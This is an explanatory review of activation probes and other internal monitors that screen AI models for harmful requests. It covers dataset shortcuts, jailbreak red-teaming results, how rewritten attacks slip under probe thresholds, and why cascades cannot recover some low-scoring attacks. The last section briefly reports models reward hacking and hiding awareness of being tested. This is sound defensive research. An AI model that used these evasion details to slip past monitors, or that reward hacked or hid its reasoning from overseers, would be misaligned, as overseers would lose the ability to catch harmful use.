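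GPT-4o then rephrased the innocent versions of AdvBench and HarmBench without changing their meaning, and the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. Since the content stayed innocent, the original phrasing must have caused most of the false alarms. But some of the replacements in the innocent versions were odd. GPT-4o had been told to choose words that resembled the originals, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", so traces of the harmful wording may have contributed too.

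The probes responded to vocabulary as well as phrasing. They flagged 40% to 80% of the prompts in the harmless half of XSTest, where the questions contain alarming words. The depth of the layer made little difference. Probes at a model's first layer, where activations still mostly reflect individual words, were 94% to 98% accurate on familiar data and caught 23% to 33% of AdvBench prompts. Probes at the last layer caught 34% to 43%.

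The models did much better than the probes when the researchers asked them whether a prompt was safe. Three models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on each of four datasets, including AdvBench and HarmBench. These datasets are fairly easy because their harmful requests are openly harmful, but the models could evidently recognize what the probes had missed.

### Testing on datasets left out of training

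A standard test splits each dataset into training and test parts, so the training data contains prompts similar to every test prompt. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this inflates a probe's score. The benchmark contained 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, ranging from ordinary emails and questions to harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that an AI agent reads. Fomin trained a probe on all but one dataset, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

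The probe's AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.996 on the standard test to 0.912 when whole datasets were held out. This means it ranked a random harmless prompt as more malicious than a random malicious one 8.8% of the time, up from 0.4%. On three other models, AUROC fell by 8 to 16.5 points.

Results also varied greatly between datasets. The Llama probe caught 91% of AdvBench but 43% of HarmBench, although both contain plain harmful requests. It caught 99% of one set of prompt injections, while a probe on a small Qwen model caught none of them. A probe with a good average may therefore still miss many of the harmful requests that a particular service receives.

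These results are still better than those of Wang and colleagues, whose probes caught at most 43% of AdvBench and 31% of HarmBench. The most likely reason is that Fomin trained on many datasets at once, which makes it harder for a probe to rely on the quirks of any one dataset. At similar false positive rates, Fomin's probe caught 60% of jailbreaks from unfamiliar datasets, compared with 29% for LlamaGuard, a text filter. LlamaGuard was much better on plainly harmful requests, catching 97% to the probe's 65%.

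The drop may be due to probes recognising the dataset instead of the attack. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, 11 of the remaining 17 were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so for those 11, recognising the source was enough to get the right answer. The source was also easy to recognise, as a classifier trained on sparse autoencoder features identified it correctly for 96.6% of prompts.

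To find features that helped only because of a particular dataset, Fomin compared each feature's weight w in the full probe with its weight w₋ᵢ after leaving out dataset i:

r = the smallest value of w₋ᵢ / w across all datasets

If a feature's weight falls from 2.0 to 0.06 when one dataset is missing, its r is 0.03, and one feature in the study had a value that low. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if r was at most 0.5. By that definition, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts on Llama and 44% on Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the cut-off, and ranged from 14% to 56% as Fomin moved the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7.

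But the shortcuts didn't explain the drop. When Fomin removed all 14 from the Llama probe, the AUROC changed by only 0.1 points, because other features carried much the same information. Fomin also removed the 16 directions in the raw activations that best identified the dataset. This raised accuracy on one set of prompt injections by 21 points, lowered it on another by 34, and made the overall result slightly worse. The directions that identify a dataset seem to overlap with those that identify an attack, so a developer can't just delete the dataset directions. None of the seven standard remedies Fomin tried closed the gap.

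### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

Legitimate work on a dangerous topic is a harder test for probes than unfamiliar data. A security analyst who examines a malicious program and a criminal who adapts it for an attack use much of the same vocabulary. To test whether probes can tell such cases apart, Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, built 450 pairs of similarly phrased requests, each with one harmful and one harmless request on the same topic. Language models drafted the requests, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled them all by hand. The pairs form four groups, and the main results come from a group of 70 pairs.

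Schwarz built an ordinary probe for each of five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each probe used a difference-of-means direction computed from 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts. Schwarz set the threshold so that about 95 of another 100 harmful prompts would score above it, then kept the direction and threshold fixed.

On a broad test of AdvBench against the harmless half of XSTest, the five probes had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999. On the 70 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, the AUROCs were 0.701 to 0.860. At their thresholds, the probes still caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests in these pairs, but they flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones.

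A developer who checked for false alarms only on XSTest would have missed this problem, because the same thresholds flagged at most 1.2% of its harmless prompts. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of those prompts. Probes can therefore perform very differently on the same test set, and neither result predicts how a probe will treat legitimate work on a dangerous topic.

The probe on Llama 3.1 8B shows the problem most clearly. Its threshold was 8.871, and it sorted the 140 requests like this:

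| Request | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (70) | 70 | 0 |
| Harmless partner (70) | 69 | 1 |

The guardrail made 69 mistakes, one fewer than if it had blocked every request. Yet the probe detected some of the difference between the requests, because it scored the harmful one higher in 58 of the 70 pairs.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a harmful request about malware scores 12 and its harmless partner scores 10, while a harmful request about picking locks scores 9 and its harmless partner scores 7. The harmful request scores higher in both pairs, but no single threshold separates the harmful requests from the harmless ones. A threshold of 8 catches both harmful requests but also flags the harmless one about malware. A threshold of 11 avoids that false alarm but misses the harmful request about locks. This happens because the score depends on how dangerous the topic sounds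 as well as on what the user wants to do.

Schwarz also chose a new threshold using most of the pairs and tested it on the rest. The Llama probe still got 46 of the 140 requests wrong (33%), compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The best of the five probes had an error rate of 23%. Schwarz had set criteria in advance for what would count as an "Entanglement Wall", including a large drop in AUROC and a high error rate even with a new threshold. Three of the five probes met all the criteria, and the other two gave mixed results.

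False alarms like these lead to missed attacks, because a service that wants to keep its legitimate users has to make its guardrail less sensitive. Schwarz trained three other kinds of classifier on the same broad data, and these flagged at most 21% of the harmless partners. But they caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests and missed the rest, even though those weren't disguised.

### What training on matched pairs recovers

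For three of the five models, Schwarz also trained classifiers directly on the matched pairs and tested them on held-out pairs. The AUROC rose to between 0.980 and 0.995, and the error rate fell to between 4% and 11%. Without further training, the same classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.930 to 0.982 on two other groups of pairs. So the activations do contain information that separates the harmful requests from their partners. The original probes were trained to separate AdvBench from Alpaca, which they could do using much cruder differences.

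It is less clear whether that information concerns harm. A classifier that only counted words, trained on the same matched pairs, reached an AUROC of 0.955, and adding activations to text-based classifiers did not measurably improve them. The language models that drafted the pairs may have worded harmful and harmless requests slightly differently, and a classifier could learn those differences. Schwarz used GPT-5.6 Sol as an automated check. It agreed with 94% of the harm labels but rated only about 72% of the pairs as similar in form.

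Activation probes clearly outperformed text classifiers when neither had trained on matched pairs. Word-based and character-based classifiers trained on AdvBench and Alpaca fell to AUROCs of 0.535 and 0.567 on the 70 pairs, close to chance, while the activation probes stayed above 0.7.

Schwarz found a compromise that needs no matched pairs. It uses about 3,000 reviewed requests in 43 harmful and harmless categories, and gives less weight to directions along which activations vary a lot anyway. With thresholds set on other requests from that collection, these probes caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests in the main group and flagged 13% to 26% of the harmless partners. On the other three groups, they caught 56% to 91% and flagged 5% to 14%. This large improvement suggests that much of the original failure came from narrow training data and a crude probe.

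Better training can't solve every case, because the text of a request doesn't always show whether it is legitimate. A security tester with a client's permission and an intruder without it can send the same prompt. The model computes the same activations for both, so no probe can distinguish them. Schwarz suggests that services also use verified evidence of a user's role and authorisation.

### Verdicts that don't depend on the rule

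Companies increasingly use automated detectors to check whether a model's outputs comply with privacy law, financial regulation or platform policy. The same request or action can be acceptable under one rule and violate another. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such detectors use the rule they are supposed to apply.

The researchers first tested a difference-of-means probe of their own on texts that each contained a rule and a scenario, drawn from 20 regulatory domains. Its AUROC was 0.952. When they deleted the rule and trained the probe again, the AUROC was 0.955. Substituting a rule from a different domain also gave 0.955. When they kept the rule and deleted the scenario, the AUROC fell to 0.563, not far above guessing. They call the probe's insensitivity to the rule "rule blindness".

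The probe had apparently learned to detect language that sounds like a violation, and tone may account for much of this. A direction fitted to separate positive from negative film reviews reached an average AUROC of 0.914 on the same compliance task.

In ordinary test data, a scenario that sounds bad usually is a violation, so a detector can do well without the rule. Sadhu and colleagues therefore built a test from 200 sets of two rules and two scenarios. An invented set about how long a company kept its records shows the design:

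| Rule | Kept for 400 days | Kept for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Delete records within 90 days | violation | compliant |
| Keep records for at least 90 days | compliant | violation |

Each rule and each scenario appears once with each outcome, so a detector has to combine the rule and the scenario to predict the outcome. Random guessing gets all four cases right in 6.25% of the sets.

The team's original probe got all four right in at most 3.5% of the sets, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.54. Training new probes directly on this test raised the best result to 11%. Guard models that read the text did no better than the original probe. Two of them never receive the rule, so their failure shows only that they are unsuited to this task. Latent Policy Guard does take a written policy as input, but its AUROC was 0.535. In a related test, it cited the right clause more than 90% of the time, but replacing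 that clause with one that allowed the conduct changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases.

Letting the model reason step by step before answering worked much better. A model with about 8 billion parameters got about 74% of the sets fully right this way, compared with none when it had to answer in a single token. The researchers tried this on only 40 of the 200 sets, and the reasoning used far more computation. The test also depends on comparing numbers, which may be unusually hard to do in one step. Even so, the result suggests that a probe can't read some judgments right after the model processes the prompt.

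### Asking the model to classify its input

Step-by-step reasoning takes too much compute to screen all traffic. It takes less to have the model start on the judgment and read its activations at that point. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) appended a short instruction to the user's message that asked the model to classify the input, and a probe read the activation at the end of the instruction. The system then discarded the instruction and answered the original message, so the reply to the user stayed the same.

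The researchers trained and tested the probes on 13 datasets, leaving out a whole dataset each time. They also tried other additions to see which part of the instruction mattered. The table gives the average change in AUROC, in points, compared with a probe that read the message alone:

| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-12B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.1 | +1.3 | +0.1 |
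| A request to read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| Classify the input as A or B | +3.6 | +2.7 | +1.2 |
| Classify the input as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +3.2 | +0.6 |

The meaningless labels A and B worked about as well as the real ones. Most of the gain therefore came from the request to classify, and naming the real categories helped mainly at a strict false positive rate of 1%. On Qwen, where the probe was already close to the maximum score, none of the additions made much difference.

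The gains were largest where the probe had been weakest. On Llama, the AUROC for HarmBench rose from 0.81 to 0.91. But adding text can also lower performance in ways that an average doesn't show. The request to read carefully lowered the Llama probe's AUROC on one dataset from 0.83 to 0.63. Classification instructions also helped probes that pool scores over many tokens, although the best wording differed between kinds of probe.

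David and Fomin claim that their probes' scores carry over better to unfamiliar data, and the evidence supports this for Llama and Gemma. They don't claim that the probes detect harm itself. They point out that the added instruction is a fixed pattern of wording, the kind of pattern that Wang and colleagues had found probes relying on.

### Gaps in a feature dictionary

A guardrail built on a sparse autoencoder can also miss a harmful request because the autoencoder's features don't fully capture the model's activation. The part they leave out is called the reconstruction error. If the information that marks the request as harmful lies in that part, no feature responds to it.

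Autoencoders used to lose a substantial amount of information when rebuilding a model's activations. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) roughly estimates that using the rebuilt activations at one layer usually made the model's predictions about as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. This estimate applies to the autoencoders of the time, and it doesn't show whether the lost information had anything to do with harm.

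A dictionary can have gaps even when it rebuilds activations perfectly. One cause is feature splitting, where a large dictionary represents a single concept with many narrow features. For example, it might have separate features for fake invoices, romance scams and forged cheques instead of one for fraud. A developer who chooses features by seeing which ones respond to a set of examples will find only the features for the kinds of fraud in those examples, so the guardrail won't monitor the features for other kinds.

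Another cause is feature absorption, which results from how autoencoders are trained. Suppose that fraud lies along the direction (1, 0) in a model's activations and the details of fake invoices lie along (0, 1). A request for a fake invoice then has the activation (1, 1). The autoencoder could reconstruct this activation with two active features, one for fraud in general and one for invoices, or with a single feature that points along (1, 1). Both reconstructions are exact, but training penalises active features, so it favours the single feature.

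The general fraud feature then responds to most fraud but stays at zero for fake invoices. A developer who looked at examples that activate it would not notice this gap. A linear probe along (1, 0) would still give the fake-invoice request a score of 1, because the fraud information is in the activation. This example shows why training can produce such gaps, but not how often they affect features linked to harm.

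By 2025 many researchers had become less hopeful about autoencoders as detectors. Fomin cites a comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues in which probes on autoencoder features did worse than probes on raw activations in 98% of settings. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that year that it was giving autoencoder research a lower priority. In Fomin's own tests with whole datasets held out, raw activations did better on Llama (AUROC of 0.912 against 0.838), but autoencoder features did better on Gemma (accuracy of 76% against 68%).

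Anthropic's interpretability team also reports a change of direction in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). It is moving away from trying to break models down completely into understandable components and giving more weight to work that could improve safety within about 18 months, including monitors that read activations.

### Single neurons as detectors

In 2026 several groups went back to a simpler unit, the neuron. Much of each layer's computation takes place in a block of neurons called an MLP. Each neuron computes one number, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it and adds the result to the residual stream. Researchers had mostly turned to autoencoders because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. But neurons have a clear advantage for monitoring because they are part of the model, so their contributions add up to exactly what the block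 computes, with no reconstruction error.

Two new papers suggest that neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had thought. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that researchers can describe a model's computation as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92% of neuron activations at each step in a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

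Short written descriptions of neurons were also used to predict whether a neuron would respond to a passage. The predictions were 95% accurate, but the comparison passages were random text. A guardrail must separate harmful requests from harmless ones on the same subject, which is harder.

A neuron that responds to unrelated subjects may still have a consistent effect. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that responds to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel author John. In both cases, it makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap, working in an Anthropic research programme, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. However, a guardrail that monitored the "John" neuron to detect password cracking would also flag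 Bible study.

Shone and Dunlap tested neurons as detectors of harmful text in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). They chose the neurons without labelled examples, using the passages that activated each neuron most, automatic descriptions of the neuron and its effect on the output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled data.

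Neurons are therefore most useful for a new kind of harm, when a developer can describe the problem but has no examples to train on. Choosing neurons this way also avoids relying on the contrast between two datasets, which led Wang and colleagues' probes to rely on phrasing. The neurons may still respond to surface cues, because the passages that activate a neuron most may share a style as well as a subject.

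## How well do deployed internal monitors catch harmful requests?

Most of the probes described so far were built for research on open models and trained on public datasets. Google and Anthropic have built monitors for their own products, and each published detailed results in January 2026. In most tests, these monitors caught the large majority of harmful requests and took very little compute to run. But Google's monitors missed 42% of one set of rewritten attacks, and these tests don't show what share of harmful requests the monitors miss in real traffic.

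### How Google trained and tested its probes

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. These prompts are hard to detect because people ask similar questions when doing legitimate security work or ordinary programming. The probes run on the prompt, including earlier turns of the conversation, but not on Gemini's reply. They take each token's activation from one layer halfway through the model and pass it through a small neural network before scoring it.

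The training set had only about 3,200 examples, nearly all short. The researchers used separate validation data to choose each probe's threshold and the best of 100 training runs for each design. They deliberately made the test data different from both sets. The ordinary prompts in the training set came from one Google product and those in the test set from another. Ordinary coding questions were absent from the validation set but made up all of that category in the test set. Very long prompts, known jailbreaks and rewritten attacks appeared only in the test set. Recognising a prompt's source would therefore have done little to improve a probe's test score, which avoids the weakness Fomin found in standard tests.

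### Finding a harmful request in a very long prompt

Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, enough for the code of a large program, and the harmless long prompts in the test averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Training on prompts that long is possible, but the activations don't fit in the chips' memory, and the training cost was 22 times as high. The researchers instead looked for a way to pool token scores that would let a probe trained on short prompts work on long ones.

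An invented example shows why mean pooling fails. Suppose a prompt of 900,000 tokens contains 100 harmful tokens that score +10 each, and the rest score −1. The average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Attention pooling gives suspicious tokens more weight, but this may not be enough. If each harmful token gets 100 times the weight of a harmless one, the harmful tokens still have only about 1% of the total weight, and the pooled score is −0.88.

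Using only the highest token score avoids this dilution, but a few of 900,000 harmless tokens are likely to score high by chance. One probe that used this method caught every long attack in the test but also flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts.

The probe that the researchers selected for further tests is a compromise. It computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest result:

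score = the largest value, over all windows, of (α₁v₁ + … + α₁₀v₁₀) / (α₁ + … + α₁₀)

Here v is a token's score and α is its attention weight. Text outside the window can't dilute the average, and a single stray token has to outweigh its nine neighbours. The probe does this calculation with ten separately learned sets of weights.

The table compares this probe with two simpler ones and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to read and classify the text. All figures are percentages.

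| | Linear probe, mean pooling | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks missed** | | | | |
| Short | 13.7 | 10.0 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Very long | 99.1 | 87.9 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Spread over several turns | 63.3 | 35.9 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Rewritten attacks | 47.6 | 43.4 | 42.5 | 20.7 |
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | | |
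| Ordinary, short | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary, very long | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Security questions | 11.4 | 10.1 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Security conversations | 8.2 | 3.3 | 11.5 | 19.7 |

The new pooling method largely solved the problem with long prompts. The selected probe, which had never trained on a long prompt, missed 3% of the long attacks, compared with 99% for the mean-pooled linear probe. The attention probe flagged none of the harmless long prompts and missed 88% of the attacks, which contradicts Kramár and colleagues' statement that attention pooling triggers too often on long prompts.

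These design choices matter mainly when the prompts a monitor sees in use differ from its training prompts. On various public datasets where training and test examples were similar, the ordinary attention probe did as well as any of the new designs.

The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model writes and improves programs, to try about 2,500 probe designs. The best design performed about as well overall as the selected probe. It was developed independently but used a similar idea, keeping the highest-scoring tokens instead of averaging over all of them.

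### Rewritten attacks

The selected probe did worst on a set that the paper calls "adaptive red teaming". Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote known attacks, and an automatic grader checked that the replies were still harmful. The probe missed 183 of the 431 prompts, and Flash missed 89. Each rewrite was a single attempt that nobody had tuned against the probe, so the test was not adaptive in the usual sense. A tester who adjusted to the probe would probably get more prompts past it.

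Miss rates on rewritten attacks varied between probes, so the 42% figure does not apply to internal monitors in general. A version of the same probe that pooled by the highest-scoring token missed only 23%, close to Flash's result. The researchers preferred the version that missed 42% because its performance varied less between training runs. The probe that flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts missed just 4% of the rewritten attacks. Its false alarm rate was lower on short prompts, at 1.9% for ordinary ones and 17% for legitimate security questions.

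Since a probe on the same layer can catch 96% of the rewritten attacks, most of them must leave some usable signal in the activations. This suggests that the harm-linked features were too weak rather than absent. The selected probe gave that signal too little weight or lost it in pooling, but recovering it still causes too many false alarms.

Part of the difficulty also comes from the prompts themselves, since even Flash, which can read the whole text, missed a fifth of them. Flash Lite, a smaller and cheaper version, missed 42%, the same as the selected probe.

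### Google's cascade

A probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model reading the same prompt, so Kramár and colleagues combined the two in a cascade with two thresholds. The cascade lets a prompt through if the probe scores it below the lower threshold, treats it as an attack if the score is above the upper one, and sends it to the language model only if the score falls in between.

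To choose the thresholds, one can start by sending every prompt to the language model, then rank the prompts by probe score and let the probe classify the easiest ones instead, working inwards from both ends of the ranking. Each prompt moved to the probe saves one reading by the language model and may add an error. Sometimes the error falls, because the probe is right about a prompt that the language model gets wrong. Because the two ends don't affect each other, the best policy for any budget always takes the next prompts from whichever end adds less error per reading saved.

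For this reason, the cascade can be more accurate than either of its parts. It did best when it sent about 8% of the prompts to Flash, and sending more made the results worse. The cascade was slightly more accurate than Flash alone even at about a fiftieth of the cost. Flash was also a better second stage than the larger and more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the error bars on most of these results overlap, so the cost saving is much better established than the accuracy gain.

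A cascade can correct a probe's miss only if the probe's score falls between the two thresholds. With thresholds of −2 and +3, for example, a disguised attack that scores −1 goes to Flash, which may catch it. An attack that scores −4 passes immediately, even if Flash would have caught it. Attacks with obfuscated activations, which the probe scores as harmless, would fall in this second group. The cascade's overall accuracy on mixed data doesn't show how large that group is.

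Google says this work informed the probes it now runs in Gemini. The figures are for the research versions, and the live monitors may use other designs and thresholds. Kramár and colleagues say the main limitation of their methods is that they don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

### Anthropic's route to a probe

Anthropic's monitor belongs to a series called Constitutional Classifiers. The company trains them on synthetic conversations generated using written rules about what is and isn't allowed. The original version, which Sharma and colleagues described in 2025, used only text classifiers. It was hard to use widely because it added 23% to the cost of running the model and refused 0.38% of production traffic.

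Cunningham and colleagues built three text-only systems before reaching their final design. The first used separate classifiers for the prompt and the reply, but testers found attacks in which neither part looked harmful by itself. The second used an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt as the model writes. It was more robust but used 50% more compute. The third added a smaller classifier that screened everything and passed about 10% of the traffic to the exchange classifier. Together with other engineering improvements, this cut compute by a factor of 5.4. The small classifier accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute because it still had to read every conversation, so replacing it with a probe was the obvious way to save more.

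The probe joins a token's activations from every layer of the model into one long list and computes a single weighted sum. In an open model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, that list would have about 188,000 entries. Chua and colleagues found evidence that harm and refusal overlap in some layers and separate in others. Because the probe reads all the layers, it doesn't depend on the developer choosing the right one.

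The researchers tested such a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had tried to get dangerous information. None of these testers had contributed to the training data. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. Probes that read fewer layers did worse. The full probe nearly matched a text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small but complete language model, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

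The 1.4% may be slightly too low, because an attack counted as blocked if the probe flagged the exchange at any point, even if the model had already written part of a harmful answer.

### How the weighted loss works

As described earlier, Cunningham and colleagues weight the training error towards the highest-scoring tokens, so that an innocent opening isn't blamed for harm that comes later. If z is the smoothed score at each position, averaged over the last 16 tokens, the weight of position t is:

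w_t = exp(z_t / T) / (sum of exp(z / T) over all positions)

The constant T sets how strongly the highest scores dominate, and the researchers used T = 1.

For example, a conversation might open innocently and turn harmful, with a smoothed score of −3 at the opening and +3 later. The conversation is labelled "harmful", so the standard training error is 3.05 at the opening, where the score does not match the label, and 0.05 later. With equal weights, the average error is 1.55, and training would push the opening's score upwards. With the weighted loss, the opening gets only 0.25% of the weight and the total error is 0.06, so training can leave the opening's score low.

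If the same scores come from a conversation labelled "harmless", the +3 is a false alarm with an error of 3.05. It gets 99.75% of the weight, so the total error is 3.04. The method therefore gives a small penalty for a low score early in a harmful conversation but a large one for a high score anywhere in a harmless conversation. This suits a monitor that can end a reply after a single alarm. Smoothing and weighting each lowered the success rate of attacks, and combining them lowered it most.

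In live use, the probe replaces the 16-token average with an exponential moving average, so the system stores only one number per conversation instead of the last 16 scores.

### Combining the probe with a text classifier

The production system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the probe's score passes a fairly low threshold, the exchange goes to a text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores:

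final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × text classifier score

For instance, if the probe gives +3 and the text classifier gives −1, the final score is 1.65 − 0.45 = 1.2. With a final threshold of zero, the system would stop an exchange that the text classifier alone would have let through.

The combination helps because the two kinds of monitor make different mistakes. On the testers' exchanges, the probe's scores correlated less with the text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Adding the probe to the text classifier also reduced successful attacks much more than adding a second text classifier did. The researchers chose the weights for that comparison on the test data, which tends to inflate results, but equal weights worked nearly as well. The activations seem to contain evidence of harm that a separate model doesn't extract from the text.

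In Anthropic's cascade, unlike Google's, the probe can't block anything by itself, however high the score. In both cascades, an exchange that scores below the probe's threshold never reaches the text classifier, so the classifier can't catch the harmful exchanges that the probe scores lowest. A low threshold reduces this risk, and it is practical because the probe takes little compute.

The system ran on production traffic throughout December 2025 in a shadow deployment, scoring real conversations without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier for a second check, and the full system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been harmful, so the false positive rate was at most about 0.05%.

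Cunningham and colleagues compare this rate with the original system's 0.38%. However, their later version of the same two-classifier design refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and the cascade of two text classifiers refused 0.036%. The probe's clear benefit was that it required less computation. The final system needed about an eighth as much as the text-only cascade and a fortieth as much as the single exchange classifier.

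### What paid testers found

Anthropic tested each system by offering rewards to outside testers, up to $35,000 in the later rounds. Testers received eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and tried to find a single method that would get detailed answers to all of them. A language model graded each answer against a list of criteria. An answer counted as a success if it met at least half as many criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards. This requirement matters because disguising a request can make the model's answers worse. Anthropic defined a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

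| System | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 28 |
| Probe and text classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. They did not find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that gets sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions.

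This is a good result for a system that costs so little to run, but there were too few discoveries to rank it above the others. If the final system were as vulnerable as the text-only cascade, the expected number of discoveries in 198,000 queries would be 1.7. Assuming discoveries occur independently, the chance of seeing one or none would then be about 48%. Even if it were as vulnerable as the two-classifier system at the top of the table, the chance would be about 12%. The evidence supports the more modest conclusion that Anthropic greatly reduced the running cost without any visible loss of robustness.

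The test conditions also changed. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with their grading criteria, and shifted the rewards towards attacks that worked on more questions. The systems guarded different models too, though the researchers argue that this matters little because the classifiers provide most of the protection.

The count leaves out many partial failures. An attack that got detailed answers to five of the eight questions would not appear in the table, although any one of them might be dangerous. A developer worried about someone who needs help with only one step would want to know how often individual questions got through.

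A system can have a universal jailbreak even if a large reward programme finds none. The programme for the cascade of two text classifiers found none in 569,000 queries, but a footnote reports that expert testers working outside it did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. That system had no probe, so their success isn't evidence against probes, but the production system could also have an undiscovered universal jailbreak.

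During development and testing, the team found that bugs in the surrounding software could act as jailbreaks, regardless of how well the classifiers classified text. A monitor can't block a reply if its output never reaches the part of the system that does the blocking.

### Why the two papers' figures can't be compared

Google's 42% measures something different from Anthropic's figures of 1.4% and one high-risk vulnerability, so comparing them can't establish that Anthropic's monitor is better. It may be better, since it reads more layers, sees the reply as well as the prompt, and combines its score with a text classifier's.

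| | Kramár and colleagues | Cunningham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Cyberattacks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Text monitored | Prompt | Prompt and reply |
| Threshold | Lowest weighted error on validation data | 0.1% of WildChat refused, in the laboratory tests |
| Testers | Prepared datasets, including automatic rewrites | People competing for rewards |
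| A failure is | One harmful prompt below the threshold | One harmful answer in the laboratory tests; detailed answers to at least six of eight questions in the reward programme |

The same probe, trained the same way, could well do worse on cyberattacks than on weapons. Many legitimate users write code and ask about security, so a cyberattack monitor has to distinguish harmful requests from similar ordinary ones. Fewer people have everyday reasons to ask how to make a nerve agent, although biologists and chemists do ask related questions.

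The two papers also treat refusals differently. In most of Google's test sets, a low score on a harmful prompt counts as a miss whether or not Gemini would have refused to answer. Anthropic's graders removed refusals and counted an attack as successful only if the model gave real help. A jailbreak must also get the model to comply, so some of Google's misses wouldn't count as successful jailbreaks.

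A miss rate per prompt and a discovery rate per thousand queries also measure different things, and a developer needs to know both. If a monitor misses 3% of attempts and each attempt is independent, a person who tries 20 times has a 46% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from failures and services can suspend accounts. Google's figures measure how a monitor handles a fixed set of attacks, while Anthropic's reward programme measured how much work it takes to find a method that succeeds repeatedly.

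### Internal monitors in late 2026

By the end of 2026, companies were increasingly using activation monitors to catch misbehaviour by the models themselves, as well as harmful requests. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for monitoring the company's internal use of its models, in which activation probes form "Layer 0". The later layers are a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. Like the two cascades, the system starts with the check that uses the fewest resources and ends with the one that uses the most.

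Interest in monitors that read a model's activations is growing partly because reading its written reasoning may become less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy activation monitors. AISI also warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

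Descriptions of a model's activations in words could give a developer more information than a single harm score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train one copy of a language model to write such descriptions and another copy to reconstruct the activations from the descriptions alone. If a reconstruction is close, the description must have preserved much of the information in the activation. The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to understand, but tests suggest that they become more informative as training continues. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. Such descriptions could alert a developer to a problem for which nobody had trained a probe.

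The interpretability company Goodfire has built probes for reward hacking, in which an AI agent gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour, and the company says its probes can detect it in real time and at scale. Goodfire is describing its own method, and success at this task wouldn't show that a probe can catch harmful requests, because someone who wants forbidden help can rephrase a request until it gets through, while an agent that cheats on a task usually can't test different wordings on the monitor.

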